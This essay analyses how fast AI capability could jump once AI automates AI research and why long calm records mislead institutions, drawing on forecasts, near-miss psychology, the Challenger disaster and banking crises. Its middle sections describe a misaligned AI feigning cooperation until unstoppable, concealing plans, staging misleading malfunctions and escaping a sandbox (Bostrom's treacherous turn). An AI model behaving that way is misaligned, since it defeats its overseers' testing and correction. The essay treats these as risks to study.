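dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises if λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. This ratio is called r, the returns to research effort.

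For example, suppose λ is 1 and software quality first doubles in 12 months. If r is 1.5, then β is two-thirds, and the next doubling takes 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, times as much work. Twice as many researchers are now doing that work, so they finish in about 9.5 months. If r is 0.8, then β is 1.25, and the next doubling takes about 2.38 times as much work, so twice as many researchers need about 14.3 months.

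| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fourth doubling | 20 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Seventh doubling | 34 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 57 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| All ten doublings | 25 years | 10 years | 4.4 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In the first year, nobody could tell the three columns apart.

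Yudkowsky made a similar argument without the equation in 2008. He thought that a self-improving system should either peter out or keep accelerating, because an exact balance between the two would be a strange coincidence. He was right about the balance, but r can pass 1 without causing a sudden jump. If r were 1.1, each doubling would take about 94 percent as long as the last, and software would have to double 11 times before the pace of progress doubled. AI will also help researchers a little before it replaces them, so some of the acceleration should be visible beforehand.

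### What is r?

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill's study of three fields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which means that each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, r stays constant and nothing else slows progress, the pace of progress reaches ten times today's within about 17 months of full automation.

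The estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent intervals for the three fields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the fields the data can't rule out a loop that fades. The estimates may be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some gains credited to better software may have needed bigger computers. They could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and they treat a cleverer AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a crowd of mediocre researchers may never match one genius.

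The 17-month figure is fragile in another way. Over those months, software quality doubles about nine times, which would have taken about 40 months at the starting pace. By the time the pace has risen tenfold, progress is only about two years ahead of the old trend. Taken literally, the same numbers imply that software quality would become infinite within another two months. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen, since computing and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come first. The calculation is more useful for showing that an r above 1 would matter a great deal than for predicting when anything would happen.

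### What could hold the loop back

Chan and colleagues identify four frictions. The equation already includes diminishing returns, but it leaves out shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard for AI, and processes that simply take time.

Computing power is probably the most serious of these. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on the same scarce chips that train and run the models. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu which implies that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. A company could avoid this limit if it could reliably predict from small experiments what would work at full scale. Researchers can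 already make some such predictions from very small models, but the published data don't show how far the method can be extended.

Data may also run short, because text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a model's answers. Most work in biology can't be checked this way, but AI research partly can, since an agent can change a training method and soon see whether the model improves.

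The evidence on hard-to-automate tasks is thinner still. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation could in theory overcome such bottlenecks, but only in a model where AI speeds up both software and hardware research. Nobody has measured which tasks will stay difficult. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

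Finally, large training runs can take three months or more, and a company can't build on a model that hasn't finished training. The company can keep improving an existing model in the meantime, or find ways to reach the same ability with less training. Even a loop that had to wait three months for every generation could produce large gains in each one, which would look like a series of jumps to an outsider.

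Chan and colleagues conclude that AI does not yet contribute enough to research to set off an explosion but is probably getting close. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to take over AI research soon. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

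METR's report on Anthropic influenced these forecasts most. The group used it to calculate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent. The group then extended several trends and reran its model, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

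| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, matched to METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in AI's speed-up of research per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

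The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks because they share much of their evidence, and a lot of it comes from one company. METR's estimates of the speed-up and of AI's share in it were both uncertain. When a measurement shows something happening that a model gave a 4 percent chance, the model or the measurement may be wrong. The group also couldn't reach firm conclusions about why its model had missed. Even so, most of these methods extend recent trends and leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they don't need r to be above 1. They would be badly wrong only if the trends bent downwards soon.

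### Missing skills and unreleased models

AI could also jump without any feedback loop if it acquired the last skill that an important task requires. Aircraft did something like this in 1919. In 1903, the Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Planes then improved steadily in speed and range, but these improvements didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The record speed then rose about fourfold in one flight.

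The same thing can happen with skills. Suppose a research project needs five skills, and an AI manages four of them 95 percent of the time but the fifth only 5 percent of the time. If success in each is independent, the AI completes about 4 percent of projects. Raising the four good skills to 99 percent would increase that to only about 5 percent, while raising the fifth to 95 percent would increase it to 77 percent. Yudkowsky gives concealment as another example. An AI that can hide most of what it does has a reason to wait until it can hide everything, which is close to what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

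AI's weakness on work that nobody can check quickly slows the feedback loop for now. But if good judgment on such work is also the main thing AI lacks, a method for training it would lead to much more progress than an ordinary improvement. Christiano argues that people will already have been supplying the missing skill, so replacing them should raise output only modestly. That holds while people can keep up with the AI. If an AI finishes its part of a project in an hour and then waits two days for a person to decide what to do next, replacing that person could make the project many times faster.

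Thresholds are at least partly predictable. Grace argues that someone watching rockets in the 1950s could have foreseen the intercontinental missile, which cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a missile must be extremely fast to travel that far at all. An AI regulator could track component skills in the same way, though it would have to guess which combinations matter.

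A company can also cause a jump by delaying a model's release. When OpenAI announced its gold-medal result in July 2025, it said it did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics for many months, according to a comment on Redwood Research's blog. Faster progress makes the jump from such a delay larger. If a company held a model back for nine months, its time horizon would be about 2.5 times that of the previous release at the old doubling time of 210 days, but nearly six times at the recent one of 3.6 months. Competition discourages such delays because a rival that releases first will take the customers, but it discourages them less if the company's best use for the model is its own research.

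Christiano himself thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. The sudden end of a ban on automated AI research could have this effect, because the models would have kept improving during the ban.

### How quickly would the rest of the world change?

A jump in AI research would speed up some fields more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development.

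Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to quantify this with simulations in which an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but each test takes just as long. An agent that always makes the best choice can therefore be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. The agent that always chose best finished in 9.4 units of time in the digital version and 902 in the physical version, where each test took 100 times as long. Compulsory approvals also slowed the most intelligent agents most, because they lost so little time elsewhere.

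These limits follow partly from how Luuk defines intelligence. A real AI might invent a quicker test or replace some experiments with simulations. Luuk accepts that the argument is weaker in purely digital fields, which include much of AI research. The time that experiments take is therefore little reason to doubt a sudden jump in AI, though it is a good reason to doubt that new drugs or factories would appear within weeks of one.

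Slow physical work does not always protect people either. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

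## Why might a calm record mislead the people who rely on it?

Governments and companies could reduce the damage from a jump by preparing during the quiet years, but the good record of those years may lead them to think they don't need to. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which this could happen. AI gradually takes over trains, cars, factory robots and military vehicles. Sometimes it fails, as when a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgment, so engineers build smarter ones, which have fewer accidents. After years of good data, people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

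A research group then develops a much more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world. Its behaviour improves as the researchers raise its intelligence, so they let it out, and disaster follows. Bostrom calls this a pivot point, where a strategy that has always worked suddenly starts to backfire.

Anyone who objected to the release would have had a weak case. Earlier alarmists had been wrong, and the statistics favoured smarter machines. Large industries, scientific careers and military plans depended on further progress, and the sandbox results were excellent. All of this is true in the story, but the researchers wrongly assume that a trend among weak machines will continue among strong ones.

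### Which parts of the story need a scheming machine?

Bostrom explains the disaster as a treacherous turn. A weak AI whose goals conflict with its makers' has a reason to cooperate, because people would shut it down or change it if it misbehaved. That reason disappears once nobody can stop it. The AI might even accept being shut down if it expected the engineers to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction in a way that taught them a false but comforting lesson, so that they trusted the next system more.

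In another version, the AI does much less plotting. Suppose its goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first, the best way it can find is to give helpful answers and earn money. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more completely. Its earlier good behaviour was not deceptive, and it has to hide the new plan only if the sponsor could still prevent it.

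The rest of the story doesn't depend on AI having aims of its own. Falling accident rates would still reassure the public, failed predictions would still embarrass the people who made them, and companies would still have money at stake. Human users could also cause the sudden change. A model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in a car but more useful to someone attacking a hospital's computers, and that danger may not show until the model can complete a whole attack.

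Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, points out that Bostrom's treacherous turn blocks the obvious reply that developers should test an AI thoroughly before they release it. He compares this to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some critics of theism argue that suffering which seems pointless probably is pointless, and so counts against the existence of a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists answer that people understand too little to make that inference. Similarly, a believer in the treacherous turn can say that an AI which seems safe may only be waiting for a chance to turn on people. Danaher argues that this response could either reduce the case for AI danger to absurdity or strengthen it.

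If good and bad behaviour are both grounds for alarm, nobody can learn anything from behaviour. That is a fair objection to the argument that an AI might be scheming, but a much weaker one to the other reasons a calm record might mislead. Someone can accept that tests and accident statistics are good evidence about the conditions they cover and still doubt that they apply to far stronger systems.

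### What should people learn from ten quiet generations?

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI progress will break from its trend at some point in the next 20 model generations, and that the break is equally likely to come in any of them. Out of 1,000 possible histories, 800 would have no break, and the other 200 would be spread evenly, with ten breaking at each generation.

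Ten generations pass without a break. This rules out the 100 histories in which a break would already have happened and leaves 900, of which 100 still have a break ahead. The official should therefore lower the probability that a break will ever come from 20 percent to about 11 percent (100/900). But in ten of the 900 histories the break comes in the next generation, so the chance of a break in the next generation has risen from 1.0 percent to about 1.1 percent.

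Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out the general rule. If L is the initial belief, n the number of places to look and i the number already searched without success, then:

belief that the thing is there at all = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

chance of finding it in the next place = L / (n − iL)

In the main example, a letter has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that it is in the desk falls to 67 percent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10 to 17 percent. Police searching a neighbourhood for an escaped prisoner are also right to be more alert at each new house, even as they come to doubt that the prisoner is in the neighbourhood.

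A more familiar way to learn from a quiet record is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the event has the same unknown chance of happening in every trial. If every possible value of that chance seems equally likely at the start, the chance of the event in the next trial after n quiet ones is 1/(n + 2). That is 50 percent before any trials and 8.3 percent after ten. Since 50 percent is too high a starting point for something rare, the table uses a version that starts at 1 percent, as if 98 quiet generations had already passed.

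| Quiet generations so far | Search model: a break will ever come | Search model: a break comes next | Constant hazard: a break comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 15.8% | 1.05% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 1.11% | 0.91% |
| 15 | 5.9% | 1.18% | 0.87% |
| 19 | 1.2% | 1.23% | 0.84% |

Given the same starting chance and the same evidence, the two models' forecasts for the next generation move in opposite directions. A constant hazard fits events that repeat under similar conditions, such as hurricanes or an employee connecting a test system to the internet by mistake. The search model fits cases where something happens at a threshold, but no one knows where that threshold is. If AI will take over most AI research at some level of ability, each generation reaches a new level, and if nothing happens there, fewer levels remain where the threshold could be.

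Neither model fits AI exactly. In the search model, the chance rises only because there is a last drawer. If a break could come at any time, with no final generation, the chance of one in the next generation would fall slightly as the quiet continued. The break might also be possible only at high levels of ability, and a quiet record is evidence against a danger only to the extent that the danger would probably have appeared by now. If the official's 20 percent were spread evenly over generations 11 to 20 alone, the belief in an eventual break would still be 20 percent after ten quiet generations, and the chance of a break in the next generation would go from zero to 2 percent. The same arithmetic applies to Bostrom's pivot point.

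The difference between 0.91 and 1.11 percent is too small to justify much by itself. The right response depends on which decision the official has to make. When deciding whether to found a permanent agency, an official could reasonably care that the overall chance has nearly halved. But there is no reason to take an emergency team off call for the next release.

### How people react to near misses

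A calm record may include events that nearly became disasters. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager who failed.

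Dillon and Tinsley then gave people a choice that involved possible damage to a rover's wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, as the screens in the supplement show, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, though they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely. If officials behave the same way, an agency's decisions could become less cautious while its written risk assessment stays the same.

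Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who knew about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 people, some of them MBA students, imagined that they had just bought a house in an area prone to hurricanes. One group heard nothing about near misses, another heard of one the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Specialist knowledge doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that experts in risk analysis and natural disasters showed it too, and that near misses also made people less willing to evacuate. Pilots' close calls may have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*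 describes research in which participants judged pilots who had close calls much like those who had uneventful flights.

But near misses can also alarm people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. This effect weakens or reverses when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses in *Close encounters*, and stresses that the facts about the hazard can be identical in both.

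Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* that people who read about an earlier hurricane that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing, or who read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The first group had become more optimistic, but their appetite for risk hadn't changed. An AI company's report that "our safeguards held and no customer suffered harm" could therefore produce a different reaction from a report that "the model got to the last step", even if both describe the same event.

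Most of these experiments asked people about imaginary situations, but *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) used real money. Its 160 participants played 18 rounds with a roulette wheel that had 18 fields, one of which cost uninsured players 18 units. In a near loss, the wheel stopped on a field next to the losing one. Near losses made no significant difference when participants stated privately what insurance was worth to them. But when they traded insurance with one another, buyers bid about a quarter of a unit more after a near loss (the average bid overall was about 2.2 units). They became more cautious, perhaps because each expected the others to react.

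This is a useful check on the earlier results but doesn't refute them. The players knew the exact odds, so they learned nothing new from a near loss. After a real near miss, people have to guess the odds, so the way the event is framed can influence them far more. House prices suggest that real near misses can also frighten people. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma review research on homes near flooded areas, including a finding that their prices fell by about 8.3 percent in one North Carolina county after Hurricane Floyd. Those buyers could see what had happened to the neighbours, which is close to what Dillon means by a vulnerable near miss.

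### How NASA got used to damage

A whole organisation can also come to accept warning signs, one decision at a time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

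Engineers first found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no erosion. They investigated, calculated that the seal still had a safety margin, and classified the problem as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan found the same sequence repeatedly: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement, an analysis, a decision to accept the risk, and another flight. She called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules, and their careful technical work changed what they considered normal.

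The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought the reasoning was bad. Some people at NASA had argued that the rings had a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. He reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Twenty-four successful flights were too few to support the managers' figure, because even if each flight had a 12 percent chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed about 5 percent of the time. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

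The shuttle's record of successful flights was even less informative about Challenger's final launch, because most of those flights took place in much warmer conditions. Forecasters expected a very cold night, and no shuttle had flown with its booster joints colder than 53°F (12°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below that temperature. All four earlier flights with joints below 65°F had suffered O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights.

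People still dispute how much normalization explains the decision to launch Challenger. Vaughan rejected the view that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule, but the presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch recommendation, also described heavy pressure in his memoir *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009). The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture left too little room for power. Outside reviewers and better statistics might have helped if habit was the main cause, but if it was pressure, the engineers needed the authority to stop a launch.

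The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 suggests that habit and pressure can contribute to the same accident. Insulating foam had broken off during earlier launches without causing a disaster. In Design World, the organisational researcher Peter Madsen describes those events as near misses that NASA came to treat as successes. The accident board blamed conflicting goals of cost, schedule and safety.

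Vaughan and Madsen chose both cases because they ended badly, which weakens them as evidence. Engineers on every large project accept some anomalies, and most of them probably turn out to be harmless. To show that normalization makes disasters more likely, someone would have to compare the anomalies that led to disaster with the ones that didn't. Until then, these cases show that a careful organisation can misread its own record, but not how often this happens.

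### Why policy stands still and then lurches

Governments could neglect a danger even if every official judged it correctly. A legislature can take up only a few large subjects at a time, and a problem that has done little harm competes with ones that are hurting voters now. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones based a theory of policy change on this limited attention in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their theory, a small group of specialists, officials and companies usually runs each policy area. They share a view of what the policy is for, and everyone else leaves them alone. When outsiders start paying attention, this arrangement can collapse quickly. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern of long stability and sudden change punctuated equilibrium.

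In the 1950s and 1960s, a specialised committee in Congress, a friendly federal commission and the industry controlled American policy on civilian nuclear power, and most news coverage was hopeful. Then critics took their case to other committees, state governments and the courts, and the image of nuclear power changed from progress to danger. This change was well under way before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A long calm can therefore end without a disaster if opponents find other institutions that will hear them.

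In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner looked for the same pattern in US federal budgets. They calculated the yearly percentage change, adjusted for inflation, in dozens of categories of spending authority since 1947, and combined all the changes into one distribution. It had far more tiny changes and far more enormous ones than a bell curve, and fewer moderate ones. A bell curve is roughly what we would expect if budgets responded smoothly to many small, independent pressures.

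Suppose a budget's yearly changes have a standard deviation of 3 percent in 95 years out of 100, and 30 percent in the other five. The overall standard deviation is about 7.3 percent. If the changes followed a bell curve with that spread, a third of them would be within 3 percent of zero, and a change of more than 30 percent would come about once in 24,000 years. In this budget, two-thirds of the changes are within 3 percent of zero, but a change of more than 30 percent comes about once in 60 years. Someone who had watched it for a decade would probably think it was much more stable than it is.

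In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found similar patterns in other countries. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen had found in 2003 that the pattern is stronger at stages where action is harder, such as passing a budget, than at stages such as holding hearings. This suggests that institutions cause some of the sudden changes themselves, rather than only responding to shocks such as wars and recessions. Because the distribution combines all the years and ignores their order, it shows that policy is usually still and occasionally jumps, but not that a longer calm leads to a larger jump.

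A long calm can also make rules politically harder to change. Companies hire staff, design products and sign contracts around existing rules, and regulators train their own people in them, so a rule that was easy to change in its first year has defenders by its tenth. Someone who proposes emergency powers then has to persuade these people to accept definite costs now to guard against a danger none of them has seen.

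The people who warn of danger may also lose credibility, often more than they deserve. One person might say there is a 20 percent chance of a break over 20 generations, while a sceptic says there is none. Ten generations without a break have a 90 percent chance on the first view and a 100 percent chance on the sceptic's, so seeing them should shift the odds toward the sceptic by a factor of only 10 to 9. But listeners who remember "there may be a break" as "there will soon be a break" will think events have refuted the warning.

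Some evidence suggests that false alarms don't have a strong effect. Dillon cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on South Carolina residents, some of whom evacuated in 1996 before Hurricane Bertha missed them. When Hurricane Fran threatened soon afterwards, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions. But those residents faced a particular storm with a forecast track. A legislature that has heard general warnings about AI for ten years has much less to go on, so it may have to rely more on the reputation of the people giving the warnings.

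### When is it right to trust a long record?

The main objection is that people who trust a long record are usually right. Passengers board aircraft because airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year and very few crash. An official who refused to learn from a calm record would waste money on dangers that don't exist and couldn't tell a good warning from a bad one. Even in the search model, a longer calm should make people less confident that a break will ever come.

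A calm period doesn't always make people careless. The Wharton Risk Center's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided in each of ten periods whether to insure a home against hurricanes. They knew the probability of a hurricane and that it would not change. Only a few of those who had insurance dropped it after several periods without a loss. Six percent never bought any, despite subsidised premiums, but a long calm can't explain this because they had refused from the first period.

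Outside the laboratory, people have behaved less steadily. In the year after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US National Flood Insurance Program sold 53 percent more new policies than before. By 2008, new sales had fallen back to their earlier level and the cancellation rate had reached 33 percent. The risk of flooding can't have changed enough in three years to explain both the rise and the fall in demand. Some households may have cancelled because they lacked money, but learning about floods is unlikely to explain most of the change.

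The reply is strongest where the record includes many trials, and AI's record includes many for some dangers and very few for others. People have had billions of conversations with AI systems, which is good evidence about how often an ordinary conversation ends in serious harm. But there have been few model generations, and each is a single trial of whether greater ability brings a new kind of danger. If every generation had a 26 percent chance of causing a break, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of getting through ten in a row without one. So after ten quiet generations, we still couldn't confidently rule out a one in five chance for each generation. Anyone who believes the true chance is far lower needs other grounds, such as an understanding of how the models work or of what limits their progress.

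Sound learning and complacency can lead to the same decision, such as a smaller budget for emergency planning, so an observer has to look at how the institution reached it. One useful sign is whether officials wrote down beforehand what they would expect to see if the danger were real. Their confidence has a basis if they did and a fair search found nothing, but much less of one if nobody looked or the tests covered only weaker models. Officials who have learned properly should also be able to say which conditions the record doesn't cover. NASA, for example, could have said that its record didn't cover a launch in freezing weather.

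How an institution treats near misses is another sign of whether it is learning or becoming complacent. An institution that is learning asks how close each one came to disaster and whether a defence or luck stopped it. More confidence may be reasonable if a defence worked as designed, but a lucky escape should raise the estimate of danger or leave it unchanged. A complacent institution would record both as successes. The experiments also suggest looking for a gap between stated and felt risk. An agency that cuts its preparations while its estimate of the probability stays the same should be able to point to some other change, such as cheaper defences or a more urgent use for the money.

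Comparing institutions would provide even better evidence. Researchers could look for agencies that had the same data about a danger but different experiences of it, and check whether those with the calmer experience relaxed more. Banking and public health have longer records of this than AI does. Researchers could also ask officials in private how likely they think a sudden change is. If their estimates have fallen much further than the evidence justifies, calm has misled them. If their estimates are still high but the rules haven't changed, scarce attention and vested interests are more likely causes, and another report on the risks of AI would do little to help.

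## What does history show about institutions after long calm periods?

Banking provides the best historical test of whether calm makes institutions careless, because many countries have had both long quiet periods and crises. Pandemic planning, fishing and flood control provide less data but more detail about what officials did. In all four fields, a calm period that came before a failure may not have caused it.

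### Quiet markets before 2008

From the mid-1980s to 2006, output and inflation in rich countries fluctuated much less than before, and economists called these years the Great Moderation. The United States had not had a large nationwide fall in house prices since the 1930s. No insured American bank failed between June 2004 and February 2007, the longest such run on record.

Under some rules, this calm directly reduced the protection required against losses. In the late 1990s, the international Basel rules began to let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they needed for the assets they traded. The models estimated value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed only 1 percent of the time. The rules multiplied the ten-day figure by at least three, but the models needed only one year of past prices, so a calm year could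 reduce the capital required.

Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of assets whose value typically moves by 1 percent a day. If price changes follow a bell curve, its ten-day value at risk is about $740 million, and it needs three times that in capital, or about $2.2 billion. After a quiet year with daily movements of only 0.5 percent, the bank could hold half as much capital, or keep the same capital and hold $20 billion of assets. If daily movements then return to 1 percent, it needs $4.4 billion of capital for the larger portfolio. It has to raise another $2.2 billion or sell assets, probably while other banks are trying to do the same.

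The Swiss bank UBS lost about $19 billion on the American mortgage market in 2007. The next year, it told shareholders that its risk figures were based on five years of data from a period of fairly steady growth.

Deposit insurance weakened in a similar way. A 1996 law stopped the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which repays depositors when American banks fail, from charging premiums to sound banks while its fund was above 1.25 percent of insured deposits. Few banks failed, so the fund stayed above that level, and more than nine in ten banks paid nothing for a decade. By the end of 2009, the fund had a deficit of about $21 billion, and the corporation made banks pay three years of premiums in advance. Depositors kept their insured money, but banks had to cover the cost when they could least afford it.

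The economist Hyman Minsky had argued since the 1970s that stability encourages this kind of risk-taking. He divided borrowers into three groups. Hedge borrowers can pay both the interest and the loan itself out of their income. Speculative borrowers can pay only the interest, so they need a new loan when the old one comes due. Ponzi borrowers can't pay the interest and need what they bought to rise in price. In good years few borrowers default, so lenders accept riskier ones, and cautious lenders lose business. Eventually a small rise in interest rates or fall in prices can ruin many people at once.

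Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov reached a similar conclusion in 2014 with a mathematical model in which nobody misjudges the risk. When shocks from outside the financial system become smaller, banks and investors borrow more. When a shock does come, they have to sell more assets, which pushes prices down further. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the volatility paradox. If they are right, warning bankers against complacency would not be enough, because even a well-informed banker would take more risk in calm conditions.

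### What 211 years of markets show

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested whether banking crises follow calm. They collected share prices from 60 countries up to 2010, starting in 1800 for Britain and the United States. They had about 3,700 observations, each covering one country for one year, and a list of 259 banking crises.

For each year, the researchers measured volatility as the standard deviation of monthly share returns after inflation. They then estimated each country's long-run volatility trend using only data available at the time, so that later events couldn't influence what counted as "low". They checked whether volatility above or below that trend over the previous five years predicted the start of a crisis, after accounting for national income, inflation, public debt, political institutions and recent crises.

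With these other factors included, the level of volatility did not predict crises, but a long period of unusually low volatility did. Volatility 1 percent below trend for five years raised the probability of a crisis by 1.01 percent. Both figures are best read as percentage points, since volatility is itself a percentage and was typically about three points away from its trend. A typical rich country has a banking crisis about once in 37 years, which is a yearly risk of just under 3 percent. If the effect grows in proportion, volatility three points below trend for five years would roughly double that risk, to nearly 6 percent. About 94 percent of such years would still pass without a new crisis.

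The effect also varied with the length of the calm. It was 0.64 points when the researchers looked back one year, 1.01 points for five years and 0.84 points for ten. The researchers suggest that people need a few quiet years to change their expectations, and that after a longer period low volatility starts to seem normal and no longer encourages extra risk-taking.

Low volatility was a useful but far from perfect warning sign. A model using low volatility alone would rate a year in which a crisis began as riskier than a year in which none did about 76 percent of the time. In a smaller sample from an earlier study of lending booms, the figure was 80 percent for low volatility alone and 85 percent when combined with credit growth.

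Danielsson and colleagues also found evidence for Minsky's mechanism. In 37 countries with data from the 1960s onwards, lending grew unusually fast after long calm periods. In 31 countries with data from the 1980s, banks and other financial firms also increased their leverage, the assets they held for each dollar of their own money. This increase remained after controlling for the growth in lending.

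Some results are less favourable to the theory. Low volatility did not predict crises between 1800 and 1913, perhaps because few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships whose owners risked their own fortunes. It also failed to predict them in 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006. The researchers attribute this to the small number of crises in that period, and the effect returned when they used those countries' full history. Still, the pattern is too weak to show up reliably within a single generation.

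High volatility also predicted crises after 1945, so the study doesn't show that turbulence is safer than calm. In emerging economies, high volatility was a significant predictor in its own right. The researchers could not rule out that high and low volatility had equally large effects. The clearest pattern is that crises were more likely when conditions became either calmer or more turbulent than people were used to.

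Calm periods did not always lead to banking crises. Volatility was low from 1949 to 1972, and the data contain no banking crises in those years. Governments then tightly regulated banks and restricted the movement of money between countries. Banks may well have wanted to take more risk, but the rules stopped them.

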